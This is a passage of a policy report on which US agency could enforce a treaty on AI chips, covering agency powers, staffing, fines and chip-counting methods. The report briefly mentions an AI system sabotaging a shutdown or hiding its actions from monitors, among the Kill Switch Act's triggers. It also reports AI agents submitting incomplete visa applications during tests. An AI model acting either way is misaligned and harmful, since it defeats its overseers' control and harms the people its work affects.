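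|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Commission | Take over the wartime atomic bomb programme from the Army | 153 days, from August 1946 to January 1947 |
| Transportation Security Administration | Put federal screeners in the country's commercial airports | One year, from November 2001 to November 2002 |

The Atomic Energy Commission is the closer parallel because it took custody of dangerous material and of secret factories that were still operating. But it would have missed the draft agreement's deadline by 33 days, and the government already owned the material and factories.

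A new agency can also hire quickly. The Transportation Security Administration recruited more than 50,000 screeners in its first year. But the cost of one recruitment contract rose from $104 million to more than $700 million, and Congress might have to accept similar overruns to hire guards for chip warehouses at the same speed. Experts who can trace a hidden cluster would be harder to find than screeners.

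### Chips that disappear before the agency opens

Even a few months could be too long to wait for a new authority, because chips are easy to move. An eight-chip H100 server weighs about 130 kilograms, and three of them, enough to make a covered cluster, would fit in a van. An owner who expected the government to take them could sell them, split them between buildings or send them abroad while Congress was still debating who should run the authority. By the time its investigators started work, the best evidence of where the chips had gone might be months old.

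Supporters can reply that the authority could start with experienced staff. The law could transfer BIS's chip specialists and export investigators, along with the powers they already use, on the day it takes effect. Congress can also include a savings clause, as it did for DHS, which keeps existing rules, licences and investigations in force when responsibility for them moves to a new agency.

This is a good reply for exports and inspections, but it is much less complete for chips that stay in the country, because no agency has the needed powers for Congress to transfer. Congress could create those powers immediately by banning the movement of covered chips and setting criminal penalties for hiding them. But the ban would only be useful if someone checked for compliance, and on its first day the new authority would have no more guards than Commerce would.

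The transfer could also damage the agencies that lost staff. BIS controls exports of many goods besides chips, and some of its agents investigate several kinds of smuggling. The Federal Emergency Management Agency is an example of the risk. It joined DHS in 2003 and then lost much of its responsibility for preparing for disasters. After the failed response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, Congress gave those duties back and protected the agency from further reorganisation.

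The safest way to create a compute authority would be to open it well before the treaty took effect. If that were impossible, Congress could let BIS run consolidation while the authority hired guards and found buildings, then transfer the staff and records to the authority on a date set in the statute. That way, chip owners would deal with familiar officials during the most dangerous weeks. Commerce might keep looking for excuses to delay the handover, so the statute should not let the Secretary postpone it.

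### Ohio under a compute authority

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act alone would leave the 4,096 H100s in Ohio where they are. A customer using all of them at half their 8-bit capacity could train a new model for about 28 days before reaching the bill's threshold.

Suppose Congress had instead created a compute authority a year before the treaty took effect. The company has already registered its chips, and the authority has checked the serial numbers. One official decides whether the cluster must move. If it must, the authority books the trucks, tells the university when its work will stop and offers to pay the company from the compensation fund. If a tray of processors goes missing on the road, the authority cannot blame another agency for a wrong count.

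The Defense Department's contract would still be a problem. The secretary of a cabinet department could negotiate with the Secretary of Defense. A commission's chair would have less influence, and the head of a semi-autonomous agency inside Commerce would probably have to ask the Secretary of Commerce to negotiate for them. None of them could order Defense to move its machines unless the statute gave them that power. Otherwise, the dispute might go to a White House coordinator.

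The outcome would be worse if Congress had passed the law on the day the treaty took effect. The company would be filing its declaration with officials who had worked for BIS the week before and still used BIS's computers. These officials could forbid the company to move the chips and refuse it an export licence, but they would still have to find someone to guard the hall that night.

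## Who decides when agencies disagree

Even a compute authority with its own trucks and warehouses would have to work with other departments. State would speak to the treaty body, the FBI would pursue owners who hid chips, and Defense would still have its own machines and contracts. The other three models would also require departments to work together, so each model needs a way to settle disagreements between them.

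The agencies could disagree about whether the treaty covers a site, for example when a network cable joins two small clusters. State might promise to show inspectors records that Defense wants to keep secret. The department guarding surrendered chips may want to destroy them quickly, while prosecutors may want to keep some as evidence.

The hardest dispute will probably be over defence chips. The draft agreement requires a state to register even its sensitive chips, so Defense could ask to be exempt from moving them and from ordinary inspection, but not from registering them.

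### The case for and against sharing power

Congress often gives several agencies the same job, or each of them part of a larger one, as Freeman and Rossi (2012) describe in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, the best-known account of these arrangements. The average federal law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, according to research cited in *When we walk in the White House, we’re joined at the hip*.

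Agencies' powers often overlap without anyone planning it, because Congress added them in separate laws over many years. Lawmakers can also choose overlap as a compromise. Suppose some members of Congress think Commerce would be too easy on chip owners, and others think Defense would exempt too much of its own work. They might never agree on a single agency, but both groups might accept the policy the two departments would negotiate. Freeman and Rossi caution that the agencies may not end up with the policy lawmakers had in mind.

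Overlap can also protect against one agency's failure. In Freeman and Rossi's example, an offshore drilling regulator neglects its safety rules, but a Coast Guard inspection of the rig might still find the problem. In Ohio, a Defense escort might notice empty racks that a Commerce official had missed. Agencies with different expertise can also make better decisions together, and Congress can learn about each agency from the other.

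The American food safety system shows the problems with dividing a job among agencies. Fifteen federal agencies have a part in it, and in 2008 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found inconsistent oversight, ineffective coordination and inefficient use of resources. When two agencies share a job, each can also leave it to the other. Freeman and Rossi cite the legal scholar Jason Marisam, who argues that this is the most common result when Congress gives two agencies the same task.

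Merging the agencies may only move their disputes inside a single department. Freeman and Rossi note that disputes over drug investigations continued after Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, and that the GAO warned the disputes could endanger officers. Mergers are also hard to pass because congressional committees guard their authority over particular agencies. Lau and colleagues describe similar resistance in the House, where some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions.

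Biber (2012), a law professor replying to the article, thinks governments will always have to decide how far to lump decisions together. For chips, the answer could differ from one decision to the next. Destroying a chip is irreversible, and a short delay does little harm if the chips are already under guard, so it is reasonable to make two agencies agree first. Registration is urgent and easy to correct, so one agency should be able to do it alone. An exemption for defence chips is harder, because the decision is urgent and a mistake could expose military secrets or hide a cluster from the treaty body.

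### Half a hall in dispute

Suppose that on the day the treaty takes effect, Defense claims an exemption for 2,048 of the 4,096 H100s in Ohio because it uses them for defence work. Commerce denies the claim, saying that the cloud company runs those chips and can rent them to anyone when Defense isn't using them.

The government would need a decision by day 106 to give the treaty body 14 days' notice of a move and still finish within the 120 days, even if the treaty body approved the move immediately and transport took no time.

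### A veto over rules

State must approve Commerce's chemical rules. If it also had to approve the chip rules, it could prevent some disputes. For example, it could refuse to approve a rule until Commerce clarified whether a defence contract was enough for an exemption or Defense had to own or lease the machines.

But as in the chemical programme, State would have no power to decide a dispute between the two departments over a particular site, and no deadline would force them to agree. The chips would stay in their racks, and one department might tell the company to prepare for inspectors while the other told it to keep them out.

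Congress could extend State's veto to individual sites. This would resemble what Freeman and Rossi call a delegation requiring concurrence, in which any one agency can block a project, as can happen when a power line crosses federal land. A veto would suit decisions to destroy chips, because the chips would stay under guard if a decision were blocked. It would be risky for exemptions, because a department that preferred the current situation could get its way by refusing to agree.

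There is little evidence on how quickly this device works. Commerce's chemical rules took six months, but that is only one case, and much of the time went to public comments. Freeman and Rossi's account of the Endangered Species Act suggests that even advice can be almost as strong as a veto. Agencies must consult federal wildlife officials before major actions, and those that ignore the advice risk penalties and defeat in court.

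### The export licensing ladder

Commerce already uses a much more precise procedure for export licences, which President Clinton set out in *Executive Order 12981* (Federal Register, 1995). State, Defense and Energy can review any application, and a department that disagrees with Commerce can appeal through three levels to the President.

| Step | Who acts | Days allowed | Latest day |
|---|---|---|---|
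| Referral | Commerce | 9 | 9 |
| Recommendations | Reviewing departments | 30 | 39 |
| First decision | Chair of the Operating Committee | 14 | 53 |
| Appeal | Any reviewing department | 5 | 58 |
| Second decision | Assistant secretaries, by majority vote | 11 | 69 |
| Appeal | Head of a dissenting department | 5 | 74 |
| Third decision | Cabinet secretaries, by majority vote | 11 | 85 |
| Appeal to the President | Head of a dissenting department | 5 | 90 |

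The order discourages both silence and casual objections. If a department doesn't send a recommendation within 30 days, with reasons and the legal basis for any denial, the order treats it as having no objection. A Senate-confirmed official must sign the first appeal, and the head of the department must sign any further appeal, so a dispute can reach the President only if a cabinet member thinks it is worth pursuing.

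Commerce has an advantage at the lowest level, the Operating Committee, because the Secretary of Commerce appoints its chair, who hears from the other departments but decides alone. Commerce also chairs the two higher bodies but has only one vote in each. The 1995 order gave a fifth vote to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, which merged into State in 1999. The four remaining departments could split evenly, and the 1995 text has no rule for a tie.

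To use the ladder in Ohio, Congress or the President would have to adapt it so that Defense could apply for the exemption. Suppose the committee's chair rules for Commerce by day 53, and State and Energy side with Commerce when the assistant secretaries vote by day 69. The Secretary of Defense appeals, loses again by day 85 and writes to the President by day 90. The President then has 16 days before the last date for notifying the treaty body, but the order sets no deadline for the President's decision.

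The process can also take longer than 90 days. The clock stops while an applicant supplies missing information, and a reviewing department can request information more than once. This delay is fairly safe in an export case because the goods can't leave without a licence. A chip statute would need a similar default, with all 4,096 chips registered and none allowed to leave the hall until someone had decided.

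Most licence applications never get near the highest level of interagency escalation. In fiscal year 2023, Commerce took about 38 days on average to process an application and denied around 2%. But deadlines don't help much if the department running the process stops meeting them. In August 2025, Reuters reported that turmoil at Commerce had left thousands of applications waiting.

It is harder to tell whether the ladder gives Defense's concerns enough weight. Lau and colleagues report that by May 2026 Commerce had approved 150,000 advanced chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon now lists as Chinese military companies. These approvals don't prove that the ladder failed. Defense may not have objected, and President Trump had already agreed to such sales, which shows that a president can settle the policy before anyone files an appeal.

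Congress seems content with the procedure. When it rewrote export control law in 2018, it included a "sense of Congress", a nonbinding statement of opinion, that licensing should be consistent with the 1995 order, according to Counsel Stack's *50 U.S.C. § 4814 (Administration of export controls)*.

### A committee chaired by Treasury

The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American businesses for national security risks. The Treasury Secretary chairs it, and its other voting members include Commerce, Defense, State, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security. For each case, Treasury chooses one or more departments to lead the review.

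The committee has 45 days for a first review and another 45 for an investigation if it still has concerns. It can add 15 days in extraordinary circumstances. In practice, its members try to reach consensus. If they can't agree, or want to block the purchase, the committee sends the case to the President, who has 15 days to announce a decision. The committee can suspend the purchase or impose temporary conditions in the meantime.

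For the hall in Ohio, a similar committee would have two advantages over the licensing ladder. Treasury neither promotes chip sales nor runs military systems, so it would be a more neutral chair than Commerce. The committee could also freeze the disputed chips on the first day, so the company couldn't sell them or swap them for older ones while the departments argued. Treasury might not be completely neutral, though, because its Secretary has been involved in the AI talks with China and might favor giving inspectors more access.

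Commerce and Defense would probably lead the review together, and neither would have much reason to concede early. If they used both 45-day periods and the President took 15 days, the decision would come on day 105, one day before the last date for notice. A 15-day extension would make the government miss that date.

The committee's record suggests that this could easily happen. In 2023, companies filed 233 full notices. The committee investigated 128 of them, and companies withdrew 57, mostly to file again and restart the clock. A chip statute should not let companies extend a review this way.

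The committee can also fail to agree. The Japanese company Nippon Steel announced its purchase of U.S. Steel in December 2023 and refiled its notice the following September. In December 2024 the committee told President Biden that it had not reached a consensus, and he blocked the purchase 11 days later. President Trump ordered another review in April 2025 and allowed the purchase, with conditions, that June. Both presidents decided quickly once the committee had finished its review, but the purchase wasn't settled until a year and a half after it was announced.

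### A coordinator in the White House

A president could instead appoint someone to settle disputes as they come up. Freeman and Rossi think presidents are well placed to do this, because no department head has the same authority over the other departments and the public blames the president when agencies work against each other. They expect this to work best where it doesn't conflict with how Congress divided the powers.

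A coordinator could settle the Ohio dispute in an afternoon if both secretaries believed that the President would back the decision. Otherwise, either secretary could ignore it. Congress may also have given the power over exemptions to a particular department, in which case a White House adviser couldn't use it on the department's behalf.

Two past cases suggest, but don't prove, that a coordinator needs at least one power that departments can't ignore. After the attacks of September 2001, President George W. Bush made Tom Ridge his homeland security adviser. Ridge had no direct authority over the departments, and several resisted his plan to merge the border agencies. Within a year, Bush asked Congress for a full department. The White House drug policy director has a stronger position, because Congress lets the director certify whether each department's drug budget is adequate. In 1997 the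 director, Barry McCaffrey, refused to certify the Defense Department's drug budget, and the department later added part of the money he wanted.

Congress could write such a power into law, but Shah (2018) warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that coordination by statute can make it less clear who answers to the President and leave agencies more insulated from presidential control. A treaty partner might welcome some of that insulation, since a coordinator who depends entirely on one president may not remain under the next.

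### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced a coordinating body for AI, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October 2026 and chose Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead it. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), it reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, an under secretary of defense.

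The Force appears to rest on the President's general authority to direct the executive branch. Executive Order 14434, which Trump signed five days before the announcement, directs agencies to use "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in many official documents. Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move* reports that the order also calls for a proposed federal definition of the new term, and describes the Force as a coordinator rather than a conventional regulator. The Force is looking at how to improve the government's response to AI incidents using agencies' existing powers. Its published tasks don't let it overrule a cabinet secretary or take charge of anyone's chips.

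The Super Intelligence Force's leaders adopted a charter at their first official meeting on 15 October and agreed to commission a report on AI risks from the President's science advisers. They didn't discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account reported by Bloomberg and repeated in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Michael is to build a system for AI companies to report breaches and other problems. The Force has 120 days to make its recommendations, which are due in February 2027.

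So far the Force has relied on pressure. After Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during tests, Clayton said that officials had immediately told the company to help those affected and prevent a repeat. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that the Force is considering mandatory incident reporting. The Force would probably need an agency with suitable legal powers, or a new law, to impose this requirement.

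Other departments are organising themselves around it. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force, which will be its main point of contact with Clayton's and will try to keep its prosecutors' cases from interfering with one another. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) describes the memorandum behind it. This could help settle disputes over chips, because the official handling one would know whom to call about a pending smuggling case.

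If the Ohio dispute came to the Force today, Defense would have an advantage because Michael is a vice chair and none of the four leaders comes from Commerce, State or Energy. Clayton could hear both sides and might understand the secret work better than most officials. But he would have no deadline, and if the two departments rejected his advice, he would have to take the matter to Trump or Wiles. In the meantime, nothing would stop the company from rearranging the machines.

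Commerce and Defense could avoid some of this by signing an agreement before the treaty took effect. The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that studies how agencies work, recommended such agreements in a proposal based on Freeman and Rossi's research. The departments could agree on a test for shared halls and on what happens to the chips during a dispute. They would still need someone to decide cases the test didn't settle.

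### Homeland Security and the kill switch

Congress may add the Department of Homeland Security to these disagreements. The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, would require developers of the most powerful AI systems to keep the ability to slow or shut them down, according to its sponsor, Congressman Ted Lieu, in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The department could order a developer to do either.

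Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* lists events that could lead to an order, including a system sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitors, and unintended AI conduct that causes at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, but wouldn't need their consent. This is a sensible way to share an emergency power because other departments can contribute what they know without delaying the decision.

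The bill would not settle the dispute in Ohio, because it gives Homeland Security no power to decide which chips are exempt from a treaty. It covers AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to develop and earn their operators at least $500 million a year. The department could order a developer renting the hall to shut down its model, but the chips would stay where they were.

The bill could also start a new dispute with Commerce, because the FRONTIER Act would let only that department restrict a model over an imminent catastrophe. If Congress passed both bills without reconciling them, Homeland Security might order a shutdown that Commerce considered unlawful. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Lieu wants H.R. 9917 passed before this Congress ends in January, and that a company could be fined $20 million a day for defying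 an emergency order. Facing a fine that large, most developers would probably shut the model down before the two departments resolved their dispute.

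## Whether the agency could enforce the duty

Even a quick decision about the hall in Ohio would achieve little if nobody could make the company obey it. To enforce consolidation, an agency needs legal powers to enter sites, seize chips and punish evasion. It also needs money, trained people, and officers close enough to get to a site in time.

| Agency | Legal powers | People | Money, 2026 | Reach |
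|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIS | Searches and seizures of illegal exports; warrants at treaty sites | 299 enforcement posts, including about 150 criminal investigators | $235 million | About 30 American cities, and 25 officials abroad |
| Energy (mainly the NNSA) | Armed protection of government sites and shipments | More than 50,000, nearly all employed by contractors | More than $20 billion | Laboratories and weapons plants |
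| NRC | Entry, records and shutdown orders at licensed sites | About 2,800 | $971 million, mostly from fees | Nuclear sites, with inspectors based at each power plant |
| Defense | Command of its own sites, but few powers over civilians | About 1.3 million active-duty troops | More than $800 billion | Bases in every state |
| Compute authority | Whatever Congress grants | Staff transferred from other agencies | Whatever Congress provides | None until it opens offices |

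The BIS total is the enacted budget that Torres reports in *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* (2026). The NRC's figures are based on the cuts it proposed for 2027 in its *Congressional Budget Justification* (2026). The rounded figures for Energy and Defense are a poor guide to their spare capacity, because nearly all of the people counted already have other work.

Of the existing agencies, BIS has the most relevant powers but by far the least money. The NRC has about four times BIS's budget but is shrinking. It asked for 196 fewer staff in 2027, and senators questioned its commissioners about attrition, according to Nuclear News' *NRC commissioners talk attrition, recruitment, retention at Senate hearing* (2026).

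### Entry, seizure and fines

Congress has written three enforcement laws that it could adapt for chips.

| Law | Entering a site | Taking property | Highest civil fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons Act of 1998 | With consent or a warrant | Items listed in the warrant | $48,119 for blocking an inspection; $9,624 for poor records |
| Atomic Energy Act | As a condition of the licence | Nuclear material, in serious cases | $372,240 per violation per day, for the NRC |
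| Export Control Reform Act | With a warrant, apart from searches of shipments | Goods that someone is exporting illegally | $374,474 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |

The Atomic Energy Act comes closest to granting a power of custody. When the NRC finds a case extremely important to national defence or public safety, it can take back the nuclear material a licensee holds, or enter the plant and run it, before the usual procedures. It must pay for its use of the plant. A chip statute could copy this provision almost word for word, although the NRC's power depends on a licence that no data centre has.

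The 1998 Act is much weaker. Under the U.S. Code's *Prohibited acts relating to inspections* and the sections around it, a warrant must list the documents, equipment and computers that officials may inspect or seize. Officials could take a server as evidence, but not remove a whole hall of lawful chips.

The maximum fines under the 1998 Act and export controls come from the eCFR's *Adjustments for inflation to civil monetary penalties*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's maximum comes from its *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). Agencies normally raise these maximums every January, but the White House budget director cancelled the 2026 increase because a government shutdown had left no price data for October 2025 (Vought, 2026, *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*).

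Three servers with a total of 24 H100s, the smallest cluster that most owners could have under the treaty, would cost about $750,000. The maximum fine for blocking a chemical inspection is 6% of that. Fines at the NRC's daily rate would exceed the price of the chips on the third day.

For the company in Ohio, with chips worth $128 million, the same rate would take 344 days. Inflation adjustments have raised the maximum fine under the Additional Protocol's act from $25,000 to $39,106, so the company could hold out for nine years rather than 14. The Energy Department can fine up to $127,973 for breaches of its nuclear export rules, according to Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Export Controls and Sanctions Regulatory Agencies Increase Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025), but those rules cover help to foreign nuclear programmes.

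Export law has the best formula, because the fine grows with the value of the goods. But an owner who hides chips hasn't made a transaction, so a chip statute would have to base the fine on the chips' market price. The multiple would also have to be much higher than two. If inspectors found only one hidden cluster in ten, the fine would have to be about ten times the gain from hiding to deter owners. Fair compensation would also help, since an owner who can sell to the government at a good price gains less by hiding.

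An agency may also need a jury before it can collect some of these fines, which would slow it down.

### Investigators, guards and prosecutors

Unlike most trade regulators, BIS has its own criminal investigators, who carry guns, execute warrants and make arrests. But they can't prosecute anyone, so they depend on the Justice Department for criminal penalties (Commerce Department Office of Inspector General, 2023).

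The Energy Department has armed agents for its convoys and armed guards at its most sensitive sites. The Atomic Energy Act gives them powers to protect government property, so Congress would have to extend those powers before they could guard chips that still belonged to a company. The Act gives the FBI, rather than these agents and guards, the job of investigating suspected crimes under it, and only the Attorney General can bring a case.

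The NRC relies on Justice in the same way. Its investigators look into wrongdoing by licensees, but the guards at a nuclear power plant work for the plant's owner, under rules that the NRC writes and tests. This arrangement could suit large data centres, which already employ security staff, but it would be a bad idea where the owner was the person most likely to remove the chips.

The Defense Department has far more armed people than the other agencies, but the Posse Comitatus Act makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress expressly allows it. Soldiers could guard a warehouse on a base but could not search a private data center for missing servers. Congress has made exceptions before, such as for emergencies involving nuclear material, and could make another for chips. National Guard troops under a governor's command fall outside the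 ban, so states could also help.

A compute authority could have investigators and guards under a single director, if Congress gave it both. It would still need prosecutors from the Justice Department.

### A bureau with 23 cases per agent

BIS's agents already have more work than they can handle. In 2025 each field agent had 23 cases on average, according to BIS's *Fiscal Year 2026 President's Budget Request* (2025), while FBI and Homeland Security agents doing similar work usually had between 6 and 10. BIS told Congress that its agents were not pursuing many possible violations.

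Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, repeated the complaint a year later in testimony to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Kessler (2026), in *FY27 BIS Budget*, said that enforcement resources were "spread too thin". He asked for $301 million for the enforcement unit, up from $122 million, and 669 posts, up from 299. The request covers 290 more agents, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Looks to Significantly Expand Enforcement in FY 2027*. The comparison with the FBI supports Kessler, although an agency asking for more money has an incentive to say it is overworked.

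The bureau's recent growth has not gone to its treaty work. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that funded posts rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024. More than half of the new posts went to an office that screens technology from foreign adversaries. Export Administration, which handles BIS's licensing and treaty inspections, gained one post in those 11 years. BIS asked for just $3.6 million for the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2026.

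BIS also hasn't worked out how many people it will need, and GAO found that it had no long-term workforce plan. The bureau wrote a five-year plan in 2016 but stopped mentioning it in budget requests after 2017. When GAO asked why, officials said the employees who had worked on it were gone. Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that BIS has since had staff turnover of nearly 20% and that the number of licences it processed fell by about 25%.

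Expanding quickly would also be risky. The Commerce Department's inspector general estimated from a sample that at least nine of BIS's 130 agents had not completed their required training and firearms tests, according to Government Executive's *The Commerce Dept. Needs Better Oversight of its Law Enforcement Unit* (2023). More than two years later, BIS was still installing the software to track those tests.

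BIS can reach more places than its size suggests. It has field offices in nine metropolitan areas, smaller offices in three more cities, and agents working from other agencies' offices in another 18. One of those is the FBI's office in Cincinnati, so BIS could get an agent to the Ohio hall within hours, but it could not keep the agent there for long without dropping other cases.

### How many inspectors

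The chemical programme is a starting point for estimating the work. The Bureau of Industry and Security hosted 67 inspections under it in just under six years. If each took seven officials three working days, including preparation and travel, the total was about 1,400 inspector-days.

The number of American sites with more than 16 H100-equivalents is much harder to establish, because nobody has had to register them. If owners kept one million H100-equivalents outside the large data centres, they could form at most about 42,000 clusters of 24. Real clusters vary in size, so the true number would be well below that. As a guide to the lower end, the country has nearly 190 universities in the top category for research, and many have several laboratories that could own a cluster.

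The estimate below uses 1,000 sites as a low case, 5,000 as a middle case and 20,000 as a high one. The high case is roughly one cluster for every American company with at least 500 employees. All three are assumptions, and so are the following:

- Officials visit each site twice, first to check the chips against the register and then to watch them leave or to install seals.
- A full team has seven people, as in the chemical programme, and each visit takes three working days.
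- A small team has two people, who finish each visit in one day, including travel.
- The 120 days in the draft agreement contain 85 working days, and nobody is ill or on leave.

| Case | Sites | Inspector-days, full teams | Staff needed | Inspector-days, small teams | Staff needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1,000 | 42,000 | 494 | 4,000 | 47 |
| Middle | 5,000 | 210,000 | 2,471 | 20,000 | 235 |
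| High | 20,000 | 840,000 | 9,882 | 80,000 | 941 |

With full teams, even the low case would require BIS to do, in four months, 30 times the work it did in its first six years of chemical inspections. Its 150 investigators could cover about 300 sites if they dropped every export case. All 585 people in the bureau's 2024 posts, including lawyers and accountants, could cover nearly 1,200. The NRC's whole staff would be just enough for the middle case if the agency stopped regulating reactors.

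The size of the team matters almost as much as the number of sites. A chemical plant may cover many acres, but two people could check the serial numbers on three servers in a morning. The full-team figures are therefore probably too high for the smallest clusters, and the small-team figures are too low for a hall like the one in Ohio, where officials would have to check 4,096 chips and keep foreign inspectors away from defence work.

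The table also leaves out guards. Each guard post needs about five people to cover every hour of the week, so two posts at each of 100 major data centres would take about 1,000 guards from the first day.

Investigations of hidden chips would take fewer people. If 5% of owners in the middle case tried to cheat, the agency would have 250 investigations and need about 31 agents to handle eight each. But these agents would be the hardest to recruit, and they would need to start before the evidence disappeared.

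At the average price of a chemical inspection, two visits to each of 5,000 sites would cost $247 million, slightly more than BIS's budget for 2026. Buying chips would cost far more. A million H100s would have cost about $31 billion at the 2025 price.

### Commerce's shortage in 2000

By 2000 Commerce had all the legal authority it needed to host chemical inspections, but it lacked the money and staff, and it planned to host fewer than the OPCW wanted. This shows what can happen when Congress creates a duty without paying for enough staff to carry it out.

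Its limit of one team at a time, with at least a week between visits, permitted 33 to 45 inspections a year, depending on their length. Under the same limit, an agency could make at most 15 visits in the 120 days allowed for chips and would have to turn away some challenge inspections.

A larger budget might not have removed the gap between visits, because Commerce also wanted the gap to protect companies' trade secrets, according to the Arms Control Association. The shortage did little lasting harm, since BIS ended up hosting only about 12 inspections a year. A chip programme could not count on such a light workload, because most of its visits would fall in the first four months.

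OpenAI's June 2026 proposal for testing AI models has a similar weakness. It would require CAISI to evaluate the most capable models before release, but would let developers release them anyway if CAISI missed its deadline. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) points out that such a requirement binds developers only if CAISI has enough staff to finish its evaluations on time. A chip statute should instead keep every declared chip where it is until an inspector has checked it, even if the inspection is late.

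### Ways to close the gap

The cheapest remedy is to inspect fewer sites. Every owner would have to file a declaration, and the agency would check a random sample. If 5% of 5,000 declarations were false, a sample of 60 sites would have about a 95% chance of including at least one false declaration. BIS's investigators could visit 300 sites and expect to find about 15 false ones. Sampling would discourage false declarations but would do nothing about owners who never declared. Someone would still have to watch the smaller clusters being loaded.

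Contractors could do much of the work. They already run the national nuclear ledger day to day, and they could drive trucks, apply seals and photograph serial numbers. But a contractor should not decide whether to seize a company's property, and only officers with legal authority can carry out a warrant. Many of the technicians who know data centres best work for the companies under inspection, so the agency would have to check for conflicts of interest.

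The agency could borrow staff faster than it could hire them. If Congress required an FBI agent at each visit, as it did for chemical plants, the middle case with full teams would need about 350 agents for four months. The FBI has roughly 13,000 agents, so it could supply that many, though its other investigations would suffer. The Defense Department could again lend trained escorts, but it has never needed thousands of them at once. Lending would also depend on goodwill unless the statute required departments to send people by a set date.

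Fines would be an unreliable way to fund enforcement. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has argued that new export agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Kessler testified that BIS's penalties rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025, but a jump that large shows how much the income can vary from year to year. Fines normally go to the Treasury, so BIS could not use them to pay salaries unless Congress let it. And the aim of a chip programme would be for owners to comply, which would leave very little to collect.

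Fees are a steadier source of funding. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2025) planned to recover 84% of its 2026 budget request, or $819 million of $971 million, through fees on the companies it regulates. *NRC asks for comments on FY 2026 fees proposal* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that the commission proposed to charge $336 an hour for its professional staff that year.

At that rate, two visits by a full team would cost an owner about $113,000. The company in Ohio would barely notice, since that is less than 0.1% of the value of its chips. For a university laboratory with 24 H100s, it would be 15% of their value, and some laboratories might hide their servers instead. The small team's cost of about $10,800 would be easier to accept. Congress could also exempt small owners. Under the 1998 Act, a chemical company that asks the Defense Department for help preparing for an inspection must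 repay the cost, but the national authority pays for small businesses.

The agency would also lose fee payers as it succeeded, because owners who had sold their chips to the government would have nothing left to inspect. Fees would work best later, when most of the remaining chips were in large monitored data centres whose owners could afford to pay. For the first 120 days, the agency would have to pay inspectors and guards before it could bill anyone, so Congress would need to provide the money in advance.

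## Which agencies understand AI chips

Money and legal powers would get inspectors into a data centre, but the inspectors would also have to understand what they found there. The lead agency needs the technical knowledge to convert different chips to H100-equivalents, recognise altered or mislabelled hardware, keep an exact inventory, run a data centre under monitoring, and confirm that a destroyed chip is beyond repair.

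### Counting and checking chips

Officials would convert chips to a common unit using total processing performance (TPP), a measure that BIS developed for export controls. TPP is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a TPP of 15,824. Scher and colleagues use the same unit in their draft agreement, where 16 H100s have a TPP of 253,184.

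The draft also has a memory limit, which would be easy to overlook. It covers any connected chips with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s, however slow the chips are. For common Nvidia chips, the two limits give very different results:

| Chip | TPP | Memory, GB | Chips needed to pass the speed limit | Chips needed to pass the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
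| H100 | 15,824 | 80 | 17 | 17 |
| H200 | 15,824 | 141 | 17 | 10 |
| A100 | 4,992 | 80 | 51 | 17 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 96 | 107 | 14 |

An official who checked only chip speed would let a laboratory keep 50 A100s unregistered, although the draft covers any cluster of 17 or more A100s. The draft also covers two eight-chip H200 servers, but not two eight-chip H100 servers.

Officials also need to know a chip's exact model. One version of Nvidia's H100, a plug-in card, is about three-quarters as fast as the version in the draft's definition. If the Ohio company had bought that version, its 4,096 chips would count as about 3,130 H100-equivalents.

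Labels can also be wrong, and Scher and colleagues warn that it is hard to tell from the outside what a chip does. Workshops in China have moved processors from gaming cards onto new boards with twice the memory. An inspector can read a chip's electronic identity and time it on a standard calculation, which would expose a slow chip sold as a fast one. But an owner could use software to slow down a fast chip, so the agency needs engineers who can tell whether a limit on a chip's speed is permanent.

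### Who has the knowledge now

| Knowledge | Main holder | Relevant work |
|---|---|---|
| Converting chips | BIS licensing engineers | Wrote the TPP measure and classify chips for their makers |
| Recognising altered hardware | Defense's microelectronics offices | Test parts for counterfeiting and tampering |
| Keeping an inventory | NRC and Energy | Account for nuclear material |
| Running a data centre | Energy's laboratories | Operate some of the world's largest supercomputers |
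| Judging what chips are computing | CAISI | Tests advanced AI models |
| Confirming destruction | Defense and the standards institute | Set methods for destroying or erasing data storage |

BIS's lead in converting chips is smaller than it looks, because the calculation is simple once someone has the specifications. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, worked out the export status of more than 100 chips from public sources, though it could not find the size of some. Another agency could learn to do this in weeks, but learning to write limits that chip designers can't easily avoid would take longer.

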